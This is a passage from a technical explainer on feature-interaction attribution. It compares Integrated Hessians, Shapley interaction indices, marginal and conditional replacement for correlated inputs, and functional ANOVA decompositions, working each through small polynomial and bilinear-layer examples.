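Marginal replacement also uses the distribution as its reference, and for independent features it gives the same pair scores as a baseline at the means. Single-feature effects can differ. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two decompositions are identical if the features are independent and the function is also multilinear, meaning it contains no powers such as x₁². Here, with mean 0 and variance 1, the effect of x₁ alone at (1, 1, 1) is 1 for a zero baseline and 1 − 1 = 0 for marginal replacement, which subtracts the average of x₁². The pair scores are 1, 2 and 2 under both methods.

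### Integrated Hessians and the missing half

Integrated Hessians, a well-known interaction score developed by Janizek and colleagues, gives a different result for this unit. It uses a network's derivatives instead of its outputs on masked inputs. Its main practical advantage is speed, because a graphics processor can compute second derivatives for many pairs of features in parallel. In a test on 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, the researchers estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

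The method builds on integrated gradients, a score for single features. Integrated gradients move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the function's slope with respect to feature i along the way, and multiply by the distance that the feature has moved:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Since φᵢ is itself a function of the input, Janizek and colleagues apply the same procedure to it. The result, Γᵢⱼ, is the amount that feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features it is

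Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

The entries of Γ add up to f(x) − f(b). Each diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ is feature i's score minus the sum of its entries with all other features. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the feature's main effect.

Try this on x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages x₂/2 along the path, so φ₁ = x₁x₂/2. Repeating the procedure on φ₁ halves it again for each feature, and φ₂ behaves the same way. All four entries are therefore 1/4:

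| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two off-diagonal entries give the pair a total of ½. The other half of the product goes to main effects, although neither feature has any effect while the other is zero.

For the three-feature unit at (1, 1, 1), the pairs get ½, 1 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 2. The main effects are 1.75, 0.75 and 1, whereas the Möbius coefficients of the single features are 1, 0 and 0. The feature x₂ adds nothing when the other features are at their baseline, so it would be a mistake to read its diagonal entry of 0.75 as what it adds by itself.

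#### How the leakage varies

If every interaction is a simple product, this leakage halves all the pair scores and leaves their ranking unchanged. Other functions leak different amounts. *Distributing Synergy Functions* gives the general rule for a product of powers and a baseline of zeros. If the exponents are mᵢ and their sum is M, each feature alone gets a share mᵢ²/M², and each pair gets 2mᵢmⱼ/M². Applying the rule to three functions gives these shares:

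| Function | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| x₁x₂² | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

All three functions are pure interactions, because each is zero whenever either feature is zero. In the last one, Integrated Hessians assign nearly all of the attribution to x₁ alone. So comparing pair scores can mislead when a model combines some features in a more curved way than others.

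#### Two repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's augmented Integrated Hessians method first gives each single feature and each pair its pure effect, which is its Möbius coefficient. It then applies Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives, only to interactions among three or more features. A single bilinear layer has no such interactions, so its pairs again get 1, 2 and 2. Sum of Powers, from the same paper, also gives each pair its whole product and differs only in how it divides larger interactions.

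Both repairs give up some of the speed. Calculating a Möbius coefficient for each pair requires the model's output with only those two features present, and 500 features form 124,750 pairs.

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) show that applying the Shapley value to itself also puts ¼ of x₁x₂ in each of the four entries, so derivatives are not the cause of the leakage. They attribute the problem to varying both features together in the second step, and propose keeping the first feature at its actual value. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 when x₂ is absent and ½ when it is present, so x₂ contributes ½ to the score of x₁. The reverse is also true, so the pair gets the full 1 and the main effects are zero. Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding the two directions gives exactly the Shapley–Taylor index. Starting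 from integrated gradients instead gives Sum of Powers.

ReLU networks pose a separate problem for Integrated Hessians because they are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining. The scores then describe a slightly different function from the one the network originally computed, a problem bilinear layers avoid because they need no replacement.

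### Which output to explain

Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities in a final step. For two classes this step is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose z = x₁ + x₂. The log-odds are additive, so they contain no interaction. At the input (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the interaction in the probability is

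σ(4) − σ(2) − σ(2) + σ(0) = 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.280.

Either feature alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.881. The second one then has little room to raise it further, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Both results are correct, and other ways of expressing the same prediction give still more answers:

| Explained output | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction |
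|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |
| Logarithm of probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.457 |
| Odds | 1 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| Accept if probability is at least 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Accept if probability is at least 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The decision is an OR of the two features with the lower threshold and an AND with the higher one, although the underlying additive model is the same. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), which deals with causal effects, therefore defines the absence of an interaction separately for differences in probability, for log-probabilities and for log-odds.

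The choice affects single-feature scores too. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied models that apply a sigmoid or a similar curve to a weighted sum of two independent features. For the log-odds, a feature's Shapley value depended only on that feature's value and mean. For the probability, it also depended on the other feature and on how much both features vary. The two explanations could differ in the sign of a feature's score and in which feature mattered more.

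Pearce and colleagues take their output directions before the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Shapley scores for the probabilities would include interactions that the softmax adds and that are absent from the bilinear layer's interaction matrix, which matters for any comparison with the weights. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) avoids this by scoring the language model's logits, which are its outputs before the softmax.

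A single logit can also be misleading, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If x₁x₂ has the same coefficient in every logit, each logit contains the interaction, but the interaction does not affect the probabilities. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because the shared term cancels.

### The conditions for agreement

Let Q be the interaction matrix, so that the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is 2Qᵢⱼ. A comparison between the weights and any of these scores first requires that:

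- the explained output is a weighted sum of the bilinear layer's outputs, with no nonlinear step after it;
- the scores and the matrix use the same features;
- the function has no joint effects of three or more features, which is always true of a single bilinear layer.

The worked example shows why the features have to match. If the features were s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ + 2x₃, the unit would be the product st, with one interaction instead of three.

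Under these conditions, the scores for a pair are:

| Score | Value for features i and j | Features must be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four Shapley interaction indices, with baseline b | 2Qᵢⱼ(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) | No |
| The same indices, with marginal or conditional replacement | 2Qᵢⱼ(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) | Yes |
| Sobol index | 4Qᵢⱼ²σᵢ²σⱼ² / Var(f) | Yes |
| Integrated Hessians, both entries added | Qᵢⱼ(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) | No |
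| Augmented Integrated Hessians or Sum of Powers | 2Qᵢⱼ(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) | No |

A Shapley interaction score equals the coefficient only when the two features' distances from the reference multiply to 1, as they do at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The Sobol index loses the coefficient's sign, but it is zero only if the coefficient is zero or one of the features never varies. Correlation between features changes the formulas that use means or variances, but not those with a fixed baseline, because they don't depend on the input distribution.

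## Correlated inputs and the choice of replacement values

When features are correlated, marginal and conditional replacement can give different interaction scores for the same model. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and an analyst removes the weight of a person who is 195 cm tall. Marginal replacement draws a new weight from anyone in the background data, while conditional replacement draws one from people of about that height. If height and weight were independent, both draws would have the same distribution, so the choice would not matter.

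### An additive model that gets an interaction

Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. For such features, the average of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is 0.8x₁. At the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Features kept | none | x₁ | x₂ | both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
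| Conditional replacement | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6 |

The model only adds its inputs, yet conditional replacement gives it a strong negative interaction. Keeping x₁ = 1 already raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.8, so keeping x₂ as well adds only 0.2. The score measures how much the two features' information about the output overlaps.

The same thing happens to shares of variance. The output's variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and each feature explains 1.8² = 3.24 of it by itself. That leaves 3.6 − 3.24 − 3.24 = −2.88 for the pair, a share of −0.8. For any correlation ρ, the pair's share for this model is −ρ. If the correlation were −0.8, the share would be +0.8, and the model would appear to be dominated by an interaction. The model is the same in both cases, so the share reflects the correlation in the data.

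Conditional replacement can even produce a nonzero interaction for a feature the model ignores. If f = x₁, then v(2) = 0.8x₂, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. The interaction is x₁ − x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0 = −0.8x₂. Under marginal replacement, the interaction is zero, as it is for every additive function.

### The dispute over which replacement is right

The dispute began with SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. In 2017 its developers defined the value function by conditional replacement but approximated it by marginal replacement, which is easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal replacement is the correct choice, not merely an approximation.

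They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Changing one characteristic may change others, but anyone can change one entered number and leave the rest alone, and the entered numbers cause the output. An explanation of the program should therefore fix the kept inputs at their actual values and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the kept inputs. This argument needs no assumptions about what causes what outside the program.

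Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that conditional replacement may give a large score to a protected characteristic that the model ignores, and an auditor may then wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional replacement gave all seven nonzero scores.

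Defenders of conditional replacement object that marginal replacement runs the model on input combinations that never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland took this position for risk management, where they found that marginal replacement gave implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) similarly argue that baseline and marginal methods give too much weight to a model's algebraic structure and too little to its statistical structure.

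The two speed sensors always agree, so conditional replacement never runs a model on two different readings. A network that learned x₁² and one that learned x₁x₂ therefore get identical conditional scores, as do any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Marginal replacement can distinguish the networks because it pairs different readings, but neither network was trained on such inputs.

### The cost of unrealistic inputs

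How unrealistic the inputs become depends on the correlation. In the Gaussian example, the two features differ by more than 2 in about 0.16% of real cases. Replacing one of them without regard to the other raises that to about 16%.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied how correlation between inputs affects importance scores computed by shuffling one column of a dataset, a form of marginal replacement. In their example, a model uses sex and pregnancy, and shuffling either column would test it on pregnant men. They generated data from a linear rule with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. The scores for random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. The scores for linear models fitted to the same data ranked all the features correctly.

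A simpler simulation showed why. The target was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were training data, but on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A score that reflects this use of x₂ describes the function accurately, but it is misleading about the data-generating process and about how the forest behaves on realistic inputs. Predictions from neural networks trained on such data also differed much more between networks in the empty regions, so an interaction found there may not recur in another training run.

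#### A real product under each method

Marginal replacement also changes the scores of real interactions. For f = cx₁x₂, someone who removes both features usually draws their replacements from the same background row, so the draws keep their correlation. The average product is then μ₁μ₂ + Cov(x₁, x₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, and the pair's score becomes

c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + c·Cov(x₁, x₂).

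The first term is the score for independent features. The extra term is the same for every input. It is zero when c = 0, so it cannot create an interaction between features that the model only adds. Drawing each feature from a different row would remove the extra term, but would produce even more unrealistic combinations.

At (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.8, the methods give these interaction scores:

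| Function | Baseline of zeros | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Ranked by absolute size, the conditional scores put the only function with an interaction last.

#### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional replacement has a practical cost too. As *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. The obvious approximation averages the model's output over the rows of the dataset that match the kept features. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this breaks down for continuous features. If every value in a row is unique, keeping any one feature leaves only that row, so every nonempty subset has the value f(x). All features then get the same Shapley value, whatever the model computes.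 All pairs get the same interaction as well:

f(x) − f(x) − f(x) + average output = average output − f(x).

Accepting rows with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

#### Staying close to the data

Several methods try to avoid both kinds of error. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted ways of changing features that reduce or eliminate unrealistic inputs. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) changes one feature by a small step and keeps the row's other features fixed. If the resulting change in output varies with the other features, the model contains an interaction. In an additive model, the change doesn't vary with the other features, even when the features are correlated. But strong correlations can still cause the method to misidentify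 an interaction's form.

Herbinger and colleagues instead divide the data into regions where the choice of replacement matters less. In their example, x₃ is either −1 or 1, and x₄ tends to be near x₃. Across the whole dataset, the two kinds of replacement give different results for x₄. Among cases with x₃ = 1, x₃ is constant, so x₄ provides no information about it and the difference disappears.

### Synergy and redundancy

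Enouen and Liu accept that conditional scores mix two kinds of joint effect, synergy and redundancy, and propose a way to separate them. Two features are synergistic if they explain more together than they do separately, and redundant if they provide overlapping information. For each group of features, they compute the covariance between the model's output and the group's conditional Möbius coefficient, treated as a function of the input. A positive covariance indicates synergy, and a negative one indicates redundancy.

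When the model is x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the pair's coefficient is −0.8(x₁ + x₂). Its covariance with the output is −0.8 × 3.6 = −2.88, and the negative sign correctly indicates that the pair is redundant. Shapley values cannot show this, because they divide synergistic and redundant effects among the features in the same way. Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap has the same limitation for groups larger than its maximum order.

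But the sign of the covariance does not reliably show what the model computes. If the correlation ρ is −0.8, the additive model's covariance is positive, so a pair that the model only adds counts as synergistic. For the product x₁x₂, the covariance is 1 − 3ρ², which is negative once the correlation exceeds about 0.58. At 0.8 it is −0.92, so the pair counts as redundant even though the model multiplies the two inputs. Enouen and Liu themselves say that such covariances conflate the two effects.

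The two effects can also cancel. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, where the features are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature explains 50% of the variance by itself, and together they explain 100%. The percentages are the same for X₁ + X₂ with independent features, so nobody could detect the interaction from them.

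König and colleagues separate the effects by fitting the best additive model to the function. They call the remainder the pure interaction, because no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce any of it. In their example, the pure interaction accounts for about 26% of the variance, and dependence between the single-feature effects subtracts the same amount. For x₁ + x₂, the pure interaction is zero however strongly the features are correlated, because an additive model fits the function exactly.

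### Functional ANOVA for dependent inputs

The pure interaction is the two-feature case of a more general decomposition. For independent features, inclusion–exclusion on conditional averages gives the functional ANOVA components. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method does not isolate pure interactions when features are dependent. In 2007, Giles Hooker, building on work by Charles Stone, proposed defining the components differently. They must still add up to the function, and each one must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its own features. A pair's component therefore contains nothing that either feature could explain alone.

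This requirement is weaker than for independent inputs, where all components are uncorrelated. The components of x₁ and x₂ can now be correlated, so the variance decomposition needs a covariance term. For x₁ + x₂, if both features have unit variance and their correlation is 0.8, each feature accounts for 1/3.6 = 28% of the variance, their covariance for 44%, and the interaction for none.

The interaction still depends on the data when the model contains one. For x₁x₂ with standard Gaussian features, the pair's component is

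x₁x₂ − ρ − (ρ/(1 + ρ²))(x₁² + x₂² − 2).

The interaction between x₁ and x₂ accounts for ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))² of the variance, which is 100% when the features are independent but only 4.8% when their correlation is 0.8. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, their product is close to the average of their squares, so an additive function can approximate it almost perfectly. The model's coefficient on the product is 1 in both cases, so a small share means only that the interaction hardly matters on this data.

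The decomposition also requires certain conditions to hold. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires every combination of values that would be possible if the features were independent to have at least a fixed fraction of the probability density it would have then. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) uses weaker assumptions, but one of them rules out features that can be calculated exactly from others. The two sensors violate that assumption, so no decomposition based on their data could determine whether there is an interaction.

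#### An exact formula for categories

For a long time, the main obstacle was computing the components. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes this as a difficult and open problem for dependent inputs, although the TreeHFD algorithm can estimate the components using sets of decision trees. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for categorical features.

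They build each component from patterns of 1, −1 and 0, with each value divided by the probability of its combination of categories. For two yes-or-no features, the pattern is 1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. Averaging over the data multiplies each value by the probability of its combination, which cancels the division. The 1 and −1 then add up to zero for each value of either feature, as a pure interaction requires.

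In this case, the pair's component has a short form. Let Δ be the second difference of the four outputs, p the probability of a given combination, and R the sum of 1/p over all four combinations. The component is

Δ/(pR) when the features match, and −Δ/(pR) when they differ,

and its variance is Δ²/R. The model determines Δ, and the data determine p and R. For "not" and "bad" in the film reviews, Δ = 3.5. Suppose each word appears in half of the sentences. If they occur independently, R = 16 and the interaction's variance is 0.77. If 40% of sentences contain both words, 40% contain neither, and 10% contain each word alone, R = 25 and the variance falls to 0.49. As the words become less likely to occur separately, R grows without limit and the variance approaches zero.

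With more features, the coefficients come from a system of linear equations, which an ordinary computer can solve exactly for up to about 10,000 combinations. If some combinations never occur, the solution is no longer unique, and Ferrere and colleagues prefer decompositions with mostly small groups of features. This keeps explanations simple, but an analyst may then attribute a product that the network computes to single features whenever the data allow it.

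For continuous features, the same group's general method replaces the patterns with polynomials divided by probability densities. The result is exact in theory, but the coefficients must be estimated from samples. In their experiments, single features and pairs often explained most of the variance in a model's output.

### One function, several splits

The same ambiguity affects models that people regard as readable. A popular design adds up a curve for each feature and a table for each selected pair, so that anyone can inspect the parts. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that effects can move between the curves and the tables without changing any prediction. For features that are 0 or 1, these are all the same function:

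x₁ AND x₂

= x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂)

= ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½(x₁ XOR x₂),

where XOR is exclusive-or. Someone reading only the interaction term would think that the model computes an AND, a negative OR or a negative exclusive-or. Continuous features have the same problem. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has two single-feature effects and a product, but it is equal to (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has only a product.

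Moving effects in this way never changes a table's second differences, so the features interact in every version or in none. The versions differ in how much of the output they attribute to the interaction.

Lengerich and colleagues choose one version by purification, which moves as much as possible out of the interaction table. Their algorithm takes the average of each row, weighted by how common each combination is, subtracts it from the row, and adds it to the corresponding single-feature effect. It then does the same for columns, and repeats both steps until every average is zero. For AND, with all four combinations equally common, the steps are:

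| Combination (x₁, x₂) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After subtracting row averages | 0 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| After subtracting column averages | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |

The result is the functional ANOVA component. With other weights, the algorithm needs more rounds, but it converges quickly.

On real data, purification changed what a reader would conclude. In a model of Californian house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this result, which had come from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco on the separate effects of latitude and longitude. In models that imitated COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, some single-feature effects changed sign. Their strength also depended on whether the researchers weighted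 all combinations of feature values equally or by how often they occurred.

Purification can also change how we interpret an experiment. An earlier study tested random forests on five simulated kinds of genetic effect, including "interaction only" and "synergistic", and concluded that forests were poor at learning interactions. After purification, four of the five had interactions of the same size, and the fifth had none. This supports a less pessimistic conclusion, that the forests were better at finding interactions between features with strong effects of their own.

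### Auditing a model or learning about the world

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right for every purpose. They tested each on a task that suits it. For the task suited to marginal replacement, they trained a classifier to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the rankings came from marginal replacement than when they came from conditional replacement.

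This is good evidence about the classifier, but the test favours marginal replacement because both change one input and leave the others alone. Real applicants may not be able to do that, since someone who earns more will probably also have a different level of debt.

To make the case for conditional replacement, one study used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them, plus noise. The researchers fitted a linear model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement did, because it gave credit to genes that the model had ignored. But marginal replacement found more of them than before when the researchers switched to a linear model that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. A biologist can therefore account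 for correlation when fitting the model instead of when explaining it.

Both tests ranked single features, and the gene result does not carry over to interactions. The simulated response was a sum, so no genes acted jointly, but conditional replacement would still assign interactions to correlated genes, as it does for x₁ + x₂. A biologist looking for genes that act jointly would do better to estimate the pure interaction in a model that predicts well, and to check that the data include cases where the genes' activity differs.

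Conditional scores can still help an auditor who wants to know what a model's inputs reveal. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Conditional replacement gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with the features the model did use. The same method could show that a lending model's inputs act as a proxy for a characteristic the lender excluded, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks could show this too.

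In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Enouen and Liu blame the failure to separate these purposes for "endless confusion". They also warn that causal conclusions about the world need causal assumptions, which most explanation methods do not supply. Even if a model predicted perfectly, estimating a pure interaction between two genes from it would not show that changing both genes would change a patient's response.

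## Interactions among three or more features

A single bilinear layer cannot produce a joint effect of three or more features, which is one reason its weights and its interaction scores agree. Two layers can produce one if, for example, one unit in the first layer computes x₁x₂, another passes on x₃ by multiplying it by a bias of 1, and a unit in the second layer multiplies these two outputs to get x₁x₂x₃.

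### How depth raises the order

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. Each bilinear layer can double the degree, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. The order of an interaction can't exceed the degree, but it can be much lower. For example, the term x₁⁸ has degree eight but involves only one feature.

The weights still determine every coefficient exactly, but there are soon too many to list. A polynomial of degree d in n inputs has up to C(n + d, d) coefficients, including the constant:

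| Layers | Highest degree | Coefficients, 10 inputs | Coefficients, 512 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 131,841 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 | 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The 660 weights and biases in three layers of ten units determine all 43,758 coefficients of each output. The coefficients are therefore far from independent, and a method that works directly with the weights and biases may never need to list them. A researcher can also continue to analyze one layer at a time, but the second layer's interaction matrix describes pairs of first-layer outputs rather than pairs of inputs.

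### Fitting a triple into pairs

Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 for the other seven subsets, so m(1,2,3) = 1 and every other Möbius coefficient is zero. The model has no pairwise term. An explanation that stops at pairs still has to put the three-way effect somewhere:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
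|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| k-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The scores of −1/6 offset the pair scores and do not mean that any feature lowers the output. Under Faith-Shap, the scores add up to −1/6 for a subset with one feature and to −1/6 − 1/6 + 1/2 = 1/6 for a subset with two. The true output is 0 in both cases, so the error is the same size for every subset of one or two features. Shapley–Taylor gives the correct output for single features but is off by 1/3 for every pair. Its squared errors add up to 1/3, twice the total for Faith-Shap.

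The pair scores do reflect something in the model. The second difference of x₁ and x₂ is 1 when x₃ is present and 0 when it is absent. If x₃ is present with probability t, the second difference averages t. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to every t between 0 and 1, so the pair gets

∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2.

Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor Shap*, give the corresponding formula for Shapley–Taylor, which for pairs has the weight 2(1 − t):

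∫₀¹ 2(1 − t) t dt = 1/3.

Shapley–Taylor puts more weight on cases where few other features are present, and in those cases x₁ and x₂ rarely have a joint effect.

A pair score of 1/2 is therefore ambiguous. The function

½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/6

contains three pairwise interactions and no triple, yet at (1, 1, 1) its k-SII and Faith-Shap scores are the same as those of x₁x₂x₃. Extending the explanation to triples separates the two functions, because k-SII, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor then give x₁x₂x₃ a score of 1 for the triple and 0 for everything else.

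#### The order depends on the reference too

Changing the baseline can create pairwise interactions even in an explanation that includes three-way terms. Suppose the model computes x₁x₂x₃ and every feature has a baseline of ½. At (1, 1, 1), each xᵢ is ½ plus a change of ½. Multiplying out the three sums gives eight terms of ½ × ½ × ½, so all eight Möbius coefficients are 1/8, including those of the pairs. In a single bilinear layer, a pair with no coefficient scores zero for every baseline. That doesn't hold here, because removing x₃ sets it to ½, and the model then computes ½x₁x₂.

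Sobol indices depend on the mean in the same way. Let the three features be independent with variance 1. If their means are 0, the triple accounts for all the variance. If their means are 1, write xᵢ = 1 + dᵢ, so that

f = 1 + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃ + d₁d₂d₃.

Each of the seven varying terms has variance 1, so the triple's share of the variance is 1/7, while the three single features together account for 3/7, as do the three pairs. For a product of ten such features, the ten-way interaction's share is 1/1,023. The highest-order interaction can therefore have a small share even when the model only multiplies all its inputs.

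### Methods as rules for dividing terms

The framework of *Distributing Synergy Functions* makes these differences easier to compare. For a fixed baseline, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a pure interaction of a group as a function that depends on every feature in the group and no others, and is zero whenever any of those features is at its baseline. They prove that every function can be written as a sum of pure interactions in exactly one way. The value of each pure interaction at a particular input is the group's Möbius coefficient.

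Linearity means that a method's rule for dividing a single piece determines all its scores, as in the derivation of the Shapley value. For the Shapley value and Shapley–Taylor, the shares depend only on the number of features in the group.

Methods that use derivatives can follow finer rules, because they also respond to the shape of a piece. An analytic function is the sum of its Taylor series, whose terms are monomials such as x₁²x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require a method's scores for the partial sums of this series to approach its scores for the function as more terms are added. If the method is also linear, its scores for monomials determine its scores for all analytic functions. ReLU networks are not analytic, so they first need the same smoothing that Integrated Hessians requires.

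Applying the rules to two monomials at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and pairs as the largest groups, gives:

| Method | x₁x₂x₃: each feature | x₁x₂x₃: each pair | x₁²x₂x₃: pair x₁, x₂ | x₁²x₂x₃: pair x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

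Squaring x₁ changes the scores only in the last two rows, where pairs that include x₁ now get higher scores than the pair without it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. They suggest rules like those of Shapley–Taylor and Sum of Powers for finding strong interactions of a particular size, and rules like that of augmented Integrated Hessians for studying interactions of every size up to a limit.

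### What on/off masks cannot detect

Shapley interaction scores with a fixed baseline use only inputs in which each feature is either at its actual value or at its baseline. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, such inputs cannot distinguish x₁x₂ from x₁²x₂:

| Input | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁²x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |

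The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ agree on all four masked inputs, so every score computed only from those outputs is the same for both. They differ at (½, ½), which no on/off mask produces. Integrated gradients follows a path through that point. It splits the output of x₁x₂ equally between the two features, but assigns 2/3 of the output of x₁²x₂ to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the more extreme example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2). The Shapley value divides the output equally between the two features, whereas integrated gradients give x₁ 100/101 of it. They consider the equal split intuitively wrong. It is reasonable for describing the effect of removing a feature, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. But it is a poor guide to small changes, because raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% multiplies it by 1.01.

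Stacked bilinear layers often produce powers of individual features. With three layers, 56 different monomials can involve exactly the features x₁, x₂ and x₃, from x₁x₂x₃ up to terms such as x₁⁶x₂x₃. The triple's Möbius coefficient for a zero baseline is the sum of all 56 terms, evaluated at the chosen input. If large positive and negative terms cancel at that input, this coefficient is near zero even though the three features interact strongly at other inputs. For ten inputs, masking gives 1,024 outputs, far too few to determine the polynomial's 43,758 coefficients. An analyst without access to the weights would also have to try other values of the features.

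This problem does not arise for multilinear functions, which contain no powers. Each group has exactly one monomial, and on/off masks are enough to find its coefficient as long as no feature's actual value equals its baseline.

### How many orders an explanation needs

Muschalik and colleagues used shapiq to test how well explanations of different orders reproduce a value function. For each subset of features, they added up the scores of all groups inside it and compared the sum with the true output. They measured the fit with an R² that weights subsets as Faith-Shap does.

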